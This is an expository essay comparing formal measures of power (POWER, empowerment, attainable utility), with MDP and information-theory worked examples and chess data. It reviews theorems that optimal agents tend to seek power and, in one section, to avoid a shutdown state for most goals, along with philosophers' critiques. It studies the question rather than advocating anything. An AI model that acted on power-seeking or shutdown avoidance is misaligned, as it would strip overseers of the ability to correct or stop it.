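# Do formal measures of power describe the environment or the agent?

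## What goes into a measure of power

A formal measure of power is a rule that takes an agent in a situation and returns a number for how much the agent could bring about from there. Three are well known. POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is the average, over many possible goals, of the best result that any way of acting could achieve. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions can send into what happens next. Attainable utility is how well the agent could do at a given goal if it pursued that goal from now on. These measures were built for different purposes. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) starts from the observation that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight, and uses empowerment to measure that kind of preparedness. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues,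 2019) was meant to clarify a dispute over whether highly intelligent AI systems would tend to seek power, which required a definition exact enough to prove theorems about.

Suppose a novice and then a grandmaster are given the same chess position, with the same side to move. The rules allow both the same moves. Should a measure of power give them the same number?

There is a respectable case that formal measures of power describe the environment. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite result under best play by both sides, either a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. Game theorists call this result the minimax value. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, looked it up for positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely. Their data contained 24.6 million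 such cases from online amateur games and 880,000 from international tournaments. The minimax value depends only on the position, so it is the same whoever is playing.

The two players would still not do equally well. Anderson and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the minimax value for the player who made it, and the blunder rate fell smoothly as ratings rose. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used Maia-2, a neural network that predicts which move a human with a given rating would play, and changed only the rating, keeping the board and network the same. It tested positions picked because the prediction switches from a blunder to the best move as the rating rises. In these positions, the network chose the best move 14.4% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Because of that selection, the gap is weak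 evidence of how much skill matters on an ordinary board.

In the chess positions that Anderson and colleagues studied, the error rate often depended more on the position than on the player's skill. For each position, they calculated the share of legal moves that were blunders. Raising that share by 20 percentage points increased the error rate by more than the difference between players rated 1200 and players rated 1800. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where about 90% of moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did where about 30% were. Anderson and colleagues compare this with the fundamental attribution error, the habit of attributing to people differences that come from their situations.

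### States, actions and value

Saying exactly what the board and the player each contribute requires a model that represents them separately. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state (the transition probabilities, or dynamics). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

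A simple example is a robot in a hall with two buttons. The left button always opens the door to a store room, and the robot goes in. The right button opens the door to a workshop one time in four, and the robot goes in. Otherwise it stays in the hall and can press again. Once the robot is in either room, it stays there whatever it presses. The example has three states and two actions.

The robot has had no goal so far. A reward function gives it one by assigning a number to each state. Suppose the reward per step is 0 in the hall, 0.5 in the store room and 1 in the workshop. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The discount rate, gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With gamma at 0.8, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.8 at the next step and 0.64 at the step after.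 The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards, starting with the reward of the state itself.

The workshop then has a value of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and the store room has half that, 2.5. A robot in the hall that always presses left gets nothing now and 2.5 one step later, so its value is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. A robot that always presses right has some value v. After one press, it has a one-in-four chance of being in the workshop, where its value is 5, and a three-in-four chance of being in the hall, where its value is v. So v = 0.8 × (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × v) = 1 + 0.6v, which gives v = 2.5. A robot that tosses a fair coin before every press has a value of about 2.14.

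The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy could obtain from it, which is 2.5 for the hall. Changing one ingredient at a time shows how much hangs on each:

| Case | Always left | Always right | Coin toss | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| Store room pays 1, workshop 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 3.21 | 4.00 |
| Right-hand door never sticks | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
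| Gamma is 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Robot starts in the workshop | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In the row for a gamma of 0.5, left becomes the better button, even though the building and the rewards are the same. The robot now discounts future rewards so heavily that the workshop isn't worth the wait for the sticky door.

Chess fits the same model if the dynamics include the opponent's moves. The minimax value of a position is its value against an opponent who never errs. A careless opponent changes the transition probabilities from that position, so a player may do better than the minimax value.

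### Information in bits

Empowerment is defined without rewards, so it uses information theory to express that an action makes a difference. The unit of information is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

In this example, the left button turns a lamp red and the right button turns it green. An observer in another room sees only the lamp and wants to know which button the robot pressed. The mutual information between button and lamp is the average amount by which seeing the lamp reduces the observer's uncertainty about the button. If the robot presses both buttons equally often, seeing the lamp reduces that uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the robot presses left nine times in ten, the observer could usually guess the button without seeing the lamp, and the mutual information is only about 0.47 bits. If the robot always presses left, the mutual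 information is 0.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could produce. For this lamp it is 1 bit, which the robot reaches by using the buttons equally often. Bad wiring lowers the capacity to about 0.53 bits if the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, and to 0 if it is wrong half the time or if both buttons turn it red. Adding buttons, each with its own colour, raises the capacity to 2 bits for four buttons and 3 bits for eight. Salge and colleagues show that when every action has one certain result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

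A robot that always presses left sends no information, but the channel it uses still has a capacity of 1 bit.

### The best of several draws

Averaging over goals requires a goal distribution, which is a probability distribution over reward functions. A simple and common choice is to draw each state's reward independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent that knows the rewards and can settle in any one of k states will then settle in the one with the highest reward, which is k/(k+1) on average.

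The k draws cut the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps, which by symmetry have the same average length, 1/(k + 1). The largest draw lies k gaps above 0, so its average is k/(k + 1). This gives 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two (both figures appear in the worked example of Turner and colleagues), 3/4 for three and 10/11 for ten. The gains shrink quickly, from 1/6 for the second option to 1/110 for the tenth. These figures assume that the agent takes the best option. An agent that chooses without looking at the options' values gets 1/2 on average, however many options there are.

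### Fix, average or maximise

Value depends on the policy, the goal (including the discount rate), the state and the dynamics. A measure of power must be a single number, so for each of these four factors, its designer must fix one setting, average over many settings, or take the maximum over them. The result doesn't depend on the actual setting of any factor the designer maximises over.

In the hall, the maximum over policies is 2.5, whichever robot is there. The robot that always presses right obtains 2.5, the one that always presses left obtains 2, and the one that tosses coins obtains 2.14, so no one could tell from the optimal value alone which robot is in the hall. The minimax value in chess likewise doesn't depend on who is playing.

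Averaging also removes particular cases, but the result still depends on the weights given to them. Suppose the robot's goal is equally likely to be the original one or the one in the second row of the table. The optimal values are 2.5 and 4, which average 3.25. A robot that presses left whatever its goal gets 2 and 4, which average 3. No single policy averages more than 3 across both goals, so only an agent that learns its goal before choosing a policy can gain the remaining 0.25. A designer who averages the optimal values therefore assumes the agent can adapt its policy to its goal, while one who maximizes the average value of a single policy does not.

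In the chess data, the blunder rate averaged over positions falls smoothly as players' ratings rise, but this average hides differences between positions. When Anderson and colleagues fixed the exact position, using endings that recur thousands of times, they found some in which strong and weak players erred about equally often, and several in which the stronger players erred more. They could find no strategic reason for the stronger players' higher error rate, since in those examples the player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up.

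A maximum still depends on the agent in one respect, because it is taken over the set of policies available to the agent. Salge and colleagues note that the maximum in empowerment assumes a controller that is free to act, whatever its usual strategy. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write the same maximum over an explicit set of agents, and a smaller set can give a smaller number. Suppose someone removes the robot's right-hand button. The optimal value of the hall falls from 2.5 to 2. A robot that has both buttons but never presses the right one behaves identically and obtains the same rewards, yet its optimal value is 2.5. Whether optimal value describes the environment or the agent therefore depends on whether "cannot press" and "never presses" are different kinds of fact about a robot.

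### Interface, capability and affordance

The first robot lacks what Abel and colleagues call an interface, which is a set of possible actions together with a set of possible observations. They define an agent as any function from the history so far to probabilities over actions, and an environment as any function from the history to probabilities over observations. The agent's function includes its memory, planning and habits. The two definitions are symmetric, so swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment. In a Markov decision process, the interface is the set of actions an agent can take together with the states it can tell apart.

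As a working definition, an agent's capability is what its way of choosing actions contributes to results, compared with other agents that have the same interface. With the original goal, the robot that always presses right beats the coin-tosser by 0.36, and this is a difference in capability because both are in the same building with the same two buttons. The definition covers the policy an agent has now, not what it could do if someone altered it. Jiao and colleagues found that the chess network's inner states encoded threats, king safety and other chess concepts about equally well at every rating, and that retraining only its final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Until it is retrained, a network that imitates a novice has a novice's capability at choosing moves, however much it encodes about the board.

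An affordance is an option that a situation offers to an agent with a given interface. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the "specific ability" to serve when standing at the service line with racquet and ball. Miles from any court and without a racquet, the same player keeps only the "general ability", because the training remains but the opportunity is gone. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) similarly separates an AI system's "absolute capabilities" from its "available affordances", the resources and opportunities around it, such as internet access, that determine which capabilities it can exercise at the moment.

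Affordance is the contested term of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats affordances as powers of things, like the edibility of an apple or the walkability of a trail. The psychologist J. J. Gibson, who coined the word, used it for something that involves both the animal and its surroundings, and a trail is walkable only for a creature with legs. If legs count, it is hard to say why eyesight or the skill to read a map should not. In a chess position, the winning move is legal for the novice and the grandmaster alike. Whether the position affords that move to a novice who would never find it depends on how much about the player is included in the description of the situation.

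## POWER: the average of the best achievable value

The definition of POWER leaves out the agent's skill. Turner and colleagues start from philosophers' dispositional view, on which power is an ability to bring things about, whether or not its owner uses it. They take power to be the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives power because it helps with many goals, physical restraint takes power away, and a deactivated agent has none. They measure ability by optimal value, and they average over a distribution of goals to cover "goals in general".

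### The definition

For an agent in state s with discount rate gamma, the definition is:

POWER(s) = (1 − gamma)/gamma × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from the goal distribution, and R(s) is the reward it assigns to the agent's current state, s. V*(s) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over the goal distribution.

The average is necessary because the optimal value for a single goal can be high for reasons unrelated to ability. In the building with two buttons, the workshop had twice the optimal value of the hall, even though a robot in the workshop can never leave, because the robot's goal happened to reward being there. Averaging over goals corrects for this, since other goals give the workshop a low reward. Turner and colleagues offer a practical interpretation of the average. If an agent periodically receives a new task from a known distribution and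 has time to reach any state between tasks, it should use that time to move to the state with the highest average optimal value.

The agent collects R(s) whatever it does next. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a philosopher's critique of the theory, explains that the definition subtracts R(s) because power should reflect only the ability to shape future states, so the agent should get no credit for its present state.

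The factor in front, (1 − gamma)/gamma, keeps the result finite as gamma approaches 1. For a reward of 1 at every step, the total without the first step's reward is gamma/(1 − gamma), which grows without limit, and multiplying by the factor brings it back to 1. The result is a weighted average of future rewards, with more weight on the sooner ones, so it is on the same scale as the rewards. For the robot's original goal and a gamma of 0.8, the factor is 0.25, which gives 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 1 for the workshop, 0.25 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.5 for the store room and 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 for the hall.

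### Worked values

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small environment in which every action has one certain result. From the starting state, an agent can go up, left or right. Going up leads to a dead end, where the agent stays forever. Going right leads to a pair of states, and the agent can rest in either or move between them. Going left leads to a similar pair, except that the agent can rest in only one of the states, the base. From the other, the lookout, it must return to the base at the next step.

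Suppose each state's reward comes independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The dead end has only one possible future, so the best achievable reward per step is the dead end's own reward, which averages 1/2.

An agent in either of the two right-hand states can choose which of them to occupy from the next step on, and it picks the one with the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so both states have a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate.

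The base takes a little more work. Let b be its reward and a the reward of the lookout. If b is at least as large as a, the agent stays at the base and gets b at every step. If a is larger, it does best by alternating: lookout, base, lookout, base. The lookout then comes at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and its share of the discounted total is (1 − gamma) × (1 + gamma² + gamma⁴ + ...) = 1/(1 + gamma). The base gets the rest, gamma/(1 + gamma). Writing max(a, b) for the larger reward, one formula covers both cases:

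(max(a, b) + gamma × b)/(1 + gamma)

Since max(a, b) averages 2/3 and b averages 1/2, the POWER of the base is (2/3 + gamma/2)/(1 + gamma). For a very impatient agent this is close to 2/3, because only the next step matters and the agent can choose it freely. For a very patient agent it falls towards 7/12, about 0.58, because collecting the lookout's reward means spending half the time at the base. If the agent couldn't stay at the base either, it would have to alternate between the two whatever its goal, and the POWER would be 1/2, as in the dead end.

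The same method works for the hall with the sticky door. At a gamma of 0.8, pressing left yields the store room's reward. Always pressing right yields 0.375 times the hall's reward plus 0.625 times the workshop's, because the robot spends some time waiting in the hall. The larger of these two values is about 0.647 on average. If the door never stuck, the average would rise to 2/3.

| State | Gamma 0.5 | Gamma 0.8 | Gamma near 1 |
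|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Base, with a lookout next to it | 0.611 | 0.593 | 0.583 |
| Hall with the sticky door | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.667 |
| Free choice of two resting places | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| One forced step, then a free choice of three | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.750 |

The last row comes from another example by Turner and colleagues. The reward averages 1/2 on the forced step and 3/4 after the choice that follows, so the POWER is 1/2 + gamma/4. This is higher than the 2/3 for an immediate choice between two resting places only if gamma is above 2/3. So which of two states has more POWER can depend on how patient the agent is.

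### The set of visit distributions

None of these calculations used any fact about how the agent thinks. The reason is clearer if we separate what a policy does from what a goal rewards. A policy's visit distribution from a given starting state lists the expected number of visits to each state in the model, with later visits discounted. From the hall, with a gamma of 0.8, a robot that always presses left makes 1 discounted visit to the hall, 4 to the store room and 0 to the workshop. A robot that always presses right makes 2.5 to the hall, 0 to the store room and 2.5 to the workshop. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its state's reward. With the original rewards, the two policies have values of 2 and 2.5, as before.

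Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions that some policy can produce from s. The optimal value for a goal is the largest total reward that any distribution in this set gives, so POWER depends only on F(s), the discount rate and the goal distribution. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount rate determine F(s). Two agents that share these and the goal distribution therefore have the same POWER in the same state, however well or badly they plan. For example, a chess novice and a grandmaster have equal POWER in the same position against the same opponent.

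The robots that always press left, always press right or toss a coin all have a POWER of 0.647 in the hall, although none of them takes its goal into account. Turner and colleagues also define a policy-relative version of POWER, which uses the agent's own policies instead of the optimal ones and would give each of these robots 1/2.

Changing the interface does change POWER. If someone removes the right-hand button, F(s) for the hall shrinks to a single visit distribution and POWER falls to 1/2, its minimum. Turner and colleagues prove that, with independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER is never below the average reward of one state, and that it equals this average exactly when F(s) has one member. POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step, if it can also stay in each of them. In a model with three states, the maximum would be 3/4.

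Other people count as part of the environment too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them proposed. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about, and by this definition each friend has absolute power over the pizza. The same person would lose that power in a group of stubborn friends. Gamma is harder to assign to either the environment or the agent, because it may represent how far ahead an agent plans, and agents with different discount rates can differ in POWER.

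### Which goals to average over

Uniform independent rewards are one choice of goal distribution. Suppose instead that every goal in the distribution gives the dead end a reward of 1 and all other states 0. The dead end then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the right-hand states have a POWER of 0, because an agent there can no longer reach the dead end.

Turner and colleagues at first excluded such cases by assuming that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. They acknowledged that without this assumption, a sufficiently tailored distribution could favour any action. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 relies on symmetries of the environment instead. It takes any goal distribution, however lopsided, and relabels the states in every possible way, which moves the rewards between states. "Most" goals then means at least half of the relabelled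 versions, setting aside ties.

The lopsided distribution above illustrates this. The example environment has eight states: the start, the dead end, and an entrance and two further states on each side. Relabelling therefore produces eight versions of the distribution, each with the reward of 1 on a different state. One version gives the dead end more POWER than a given right-hand state. Two versions, those that put the reward on the right-hand state or its neighbour, give the right-hand state more. In the other five, both have a POWER of 0. The right-hand state therefore comes out ahead in twice as many versions as the dead end, even though the original distribution favoured the dead end. Relabelling leaves uniform independent rewards unchanged, so for them the comparison of 2/3 with 1/2 is enough.

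Relabelling can't settle every comparison. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power predicts which one an agent is more likely to choose, if all we know about its goals is that they don't favour any outcome in advance, exclude no possibility and aren't indifferent to everything. In the three-outcome case, the proof compares two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the others with a probability of 1/2. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

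An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for two outcomes and 0 for the third, gets 1 from the first option and 4/5 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other two, gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Relabelling the outcomes never turns one kind of agent into the other, so it doesn't help compare the options. With uniform independent utilities, the first option averages 0.625 and the second 0.6. Reporting these averages as amounts of power assumes something about how hard agents are to please.

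Tarsney finds cases where the ranking holds regardless. If the distributions available in one situation include all those available in another, plus others, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first situation. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other situation for every agent that maximises expected utility.

### When optimal policies seek POWER

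Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Their theorems relate POWER-seeking to optimality. They assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that follows an optimal policy for rewards that depend only on the state.

The central premise is that one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every member of the smaller set into a member of the larger. An agent in the dead end has only one visit distribution, staying there for ever. Swapping the labels of the dead end and the base turns this into staying at the base for ever, which an agent at the base can do. The base's set therefore contains a copy of the dead end's, and by a similar swap each right-hand state's set contains a copy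 of the base's.

The first theorem is that if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at every discount rate, for most goal distributions in the relabelling sense. For the second theorem, suppose that two actions lead into separate regions, that the agent can reach each region only through the action that leads to it, and that the first region contains a copy of the second. Then, for most goal distributions, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second. In the example, this means going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left for most goal distributions.

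For shutdown, Turner and colleagues use a version for very patient agents, which counts only the patterns of visits that an agent can keep up indefinitely. They apply it to a textbook grid with eleven states, where the agent can rest in any state. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each state has a 1/11 chance of being the best, so a patient optimal agent avoids any given state, such as one representing shutdown, for 10/11 of goals. For the small environment, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that avoiding the dead end maximises average reward for at least three-quarters of the relabelled versions of any reward function. The earlier theorem guaranteed only half. The dead end is one of four states in which the agent can rest, and adding more such states elsewhere strengthens the tendency to avoid it.

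All these premises are symmetries of the environment. One checks them by comparing parts of a transition diagram, and the only fact one needs about the agent is that it optimises.

The conclusions can fail when their premises don't hold. Suppose a robot at an entrance can go through either of two doors. One opens into a lounge, where it can rest or walk on into a corridor. The other opens straight into the corridor, which leads to two offices. The robot can rest in either office but not in the corridor. With uniform independent rewards and a gamma close to 1, the lounge has a POWER of 3/4, because the robot there can still choose among three resting places. The corridor has a POWER of 2/3. Yet entering the lounge is optimal for only a third of goals, those that give the lounge the highest reward. For the rest, an office is best, and the robot should go straight to the corridor.

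In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) calls this kind of move a detour. The two doors don't lead to separate regions, so the theorem about actions doesn't apply. The lounge's POWER includes the value of reaching the offices, even though the robot has a shorter way to reach them.

Averaging over goals that the agent doesn't have also answers a complaint by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes. Gallow observes that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, then power is useful by definition, which makes its usefulness uninteresting. POWER isn't useful by definition, because more of it can be useless to a particular agent. The theorems identify conditions under which it is usually useful.

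An agent with a single goal also has to give up POWER at some point to achieve anything. Turner and colleagues compare this to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. They prove that in the limit where gamma is 1, no action can be expected to increase POWER, and an agent that can stay where it is keeps the most POWER by doing so. In *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online exchange with Turner (TurnTrout), a critic objected that on this definition a student who takes a gap year keeps more POWER than one who starts college. The critic argued that paying tuition, and so losing the choice of whether to pay it, doesn't make anyone less powerful in the ordinary sense.

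TurnTrout replied that the answer depends on time preference. College irreversibly closes off some careers, which lowers POWER for a very patient agent, but it also brings many careers closer, which raises POWER for a less patient one. This fairly describes how the formula behaves, but the formula still differs from ordinary usage, in which a person who has committed to a career can be very powerful within it.

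### From most goals to a particular agent

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, so the theorems don't prove that real systems will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to many other ways of making decisions, from random choice to learning by interaction, as long as changing a parameter can redirect the decisions towards different outcomes. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that presents the original theorems. In it, he calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims" but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

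Thorstad objects to the relabelling itself. An agent in the small environment that values the dead end at 3, the base and lookout at 2 and the two right-hand states at 1 will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling those values would produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but this agent acts on the values it has. The shuffled values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them, and Thorstad doubts that this follows from the shuffling. Someone who helps an old lady across the street, and is appalled at the idea of robbing her, was not close to having those two attitudes reversed. How likely an agent is to have particular goals depends on its learning and training, which the model doesn't include.

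This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from the theorems alone. It is a weaker objection to POWER as a measure, because a count of relabelled goals can still describe what an environment makes available even if no agent has most of those goals.

Thorstad's other example, which does bear on the measure, replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can go from any state there to any other in one step. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both the left and the right region, and the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most goals. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Either designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much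 alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide from the start.

With uniform independent rewards, a state in a Dreamland of 99 states has a POWER of 0.99 if the agent can also rest in any of them. The dead end that Dreamland replaced had a POWER of 0.5. Both figures are correct for their models, and they differ because the modeller can treat 99 ways of counting sheep as 99 states or as one.

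## Empowerment: how much actions can determine what follows

Unlike POWER, whose value depends on the goal distribution, empowerment is defined without goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as something an animal or a robot could try to keep high when it has no particular task. According to Salge and colleagues, the same formula should apply to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. An agent has zero empowerment, which they equate with death, if nothing it does makes a difference that it can perceive.

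### The definition

For an agent in state s that is about to take n actions, empowerment is:

E(s, n) = max over p of I(A; O)

A is the sequence of n actions, O is what the agent's sensors show after the last one, and I is the mutual information between A and O when the agent starts in s. The maximum of I over all probability distributions p on action sequences is a channel capacity. The agent commits to a sequence at the start and carries it out without consulting its sensors until the end.

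In a deterministic world, knowing A removes all uncertainty about O. That uncertainty is greatest, at log2 N bits, when all N possible readings are equally likely. Empowerment in such a world is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps.

A robot in a room of three by three cells can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. A move against a wall leaves it in place, and its sensors show its position. From the centre, it can reach five cells in one step and all nine in two. If someone builds a wall between the left column and the rest of the room, with an opening in the bottom row, the robot can reach only four cells from the centre in one step and seven in two.

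| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, no wall | 2.32 bits (5 cells) | 3.17 (9) | 3.17 (9) | 3.17 (9) |
| Centre, with wall | 2.00 (4) | 2.81 (7) | 3.17 (9) | 3.17 (9) |
| Top left corner, no wall | 1.58 (3) | 2.58 (6) | 3.17 (9) | 3.17 (9) |
| Top left corner, with wall | 1.00 (2) | 1.58 (3) | 2.58 (6) | 3.17 (9) |

With six steps, the robot can reach every cell from any starting position, so its empowerment no longer depends on the wall or on where it starts. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which every situation looks alike to an all-powerful agent. The same happens if an agent's sensors record every action it has taken, because it can then tell all its action sequences apart. Empowerment distinguishes between situations only if the horizon and the sensors are limited enough.

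Klyubin and colleagues first computed empowerment for a maze of ten by ten cells, with the same five actions. Over five steps, it ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so an agent could reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. On open ground it could reach 61, for 5.93 bits. Positions with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covers only five steps. This relationship does not always hold. In a world with a movable box, the box has no effect on empowerment until the agent can reach it within n steps.

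### A distribution that no agent has to follow

The maximum over p is needed because assuming that all actions are equally likely can understate how much the agent's actions can determine what follows. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If the agent chose uniformly, it would reach state 1 in 99% of cases, and the mutual information would be only 0.056 nats (they give it as roughly 0.05). A nat, the unit that natural logarithms produce, is about 1.44 bits. The mutual information is highest when the agent takes the last action half the time. It is then 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, as it should be for two distinguishable results.

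The usual way to find the best p is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from equal probabilities and measures how much each action's results differ from the average results. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of that difference, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats. In the example, the first round multiplies the odd action's probability by 100, from 0.01 to 1, and raises the combined probability of the other 99 from 0.99 to 1. Rescaling gives one half to the odd action and one half to the other 99 combined, so one round is enough. It generally takes more rounds when results are uncertain.

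Longer horizons make the uniform assumption worse. Jung and colleagues also computed a case with two actions and three states, one of which is a trap, and expressed the results as an effective number of outcomes, the exponential of the mutual information in nats. For one of the other two states, uniform choice gives 2 outcomes after one step, which is the maximum. After five steps the maximum is still 2, but uniform choice gives only 1.14 because many of the 32 possible action sequences end in the trap.

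The distribution that achieves capacity doesn't predict what the agent will do. An agent that wants to be in state 1 should never take the odd action, but its empowerment is still 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the maximising policy "a device for scoring the state". Even an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't follow this policy. It calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest value. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) describes the sequences inside the calculation as "probing" actions, which the agent never carries out.

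Jung and colleagues justify the maximum by saying that their model describes the agent's body but no controller, so it contains no actual distribution of actions to use instead.

Empowerment also contains no goals, yet it can still be higher in places that matter for a task. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, with no reward for delivering passengers. Empowerment was generally higher in the centre than in the corners. It also rose at and near the place where a passenger was waiting or, if the passenger was already in the taxi, the destination. The pick-up or drop-off action has an effect in those places, which gives the taxi one more way to change the world.

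### Sensors, actuators and noise

Although it ignores the controller, empowerment depends on the agent's body. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this with a box on an open grid, varying whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensors showed where the box was. Two steps are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose the box is directly east of a robot with the five actions from before:

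| | Sensors show the box | Sensors don't show the box |
|---|---|---|
| Robot can push the box | 4.00 bits (16 results) | 3.70 bits (13 results) |
| Box is fixed | 3.46 bits (11 results) | 3.46 bits (11 results) |

If the robot can push the box but not perceive it, it has the same 13 possible end positions as on empty ground. A robot that also perceives the box has no more influence over the world, but it can distinguish three more results. For example, it can step east and back, which returns it to its starting cell with the box moved. A fixed box blocks two end positions, and perceiving it doesn't add any distinguishable results.

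An agent's knowledge of its present situation can matter in the same way. Suppose every room in a building has the two buttons and the red and green lamp from before, but the wiring is reversed in half the rooms. The capacity in each room is still 1 bit. If the robot can't tell which kind of room it is in, each button is, as far as it knows, equally likely to give red or green, so the capacity is 0. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, make the same point about an endless grid, where four possible moves give 2 bits of empowerment to an agent that knows its position and none to one that doesn't. In their own experiments they assume that the agent knows the exact state of the world, which amounts to computing empowerment from the outside. An agent's own estimate can also be wrong, for instance if it mistakes a barely explored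 place for an unpredictable one. Such a mistake affects its choices but not its actual empowerment.

A version for continuous quantities such as angles and speeds makes the agent's contribution explicit. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the future state as a linear response to small actions, and assume that actions and noise follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. A matrix F contains the strength of the response to each action. A sensor matrix C selects the parts of the state that the agent perceives or wants to control. An action budget P limits the total variance of the actions, and the sensors add noise. With a single action and a single sensor, their formula reduces to:

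E = ½ log2(1 + C² × F² × P/N)

N is the variance of the noise. If C, F and N are all 1, a budget of 3 gives 1 bit, a budget of 15 gives 2 bits and a budget of 63 gives 3 bits, so each additional bit takes about four times the budget. If C is 0, empowerment is 0 whatever the budget. When there are several actions and sensors, the best distribution allocates the budget first to the effects that the sensors register most clearly.

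C and P belong to the agent. F depends on both the agent's body and its surroundings, since the same motor moves a light arm further than a heavy one. The surroundings include other agents. Shah and colleagues joined two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon, gave each a motor at its hinge and a sensor for its angle, and varied the motors' maximum torque. The formula for each pendulum treats the other's actions as noise. When each acted to increase its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one back. When the right-hand pendulum instead acted to increase the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one could stand upright with torques that were otherwise too small.

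The choice of sensors may also change behaviour a great deal. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, each with a sensor only for its own heading, Shah and colleagues found that agents seeking empowerment split into two streams moving in opposite directions. An earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents maximised the number of different views they could reach, produced a single flock moving together. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that the sensors caused the difference in behaviour.

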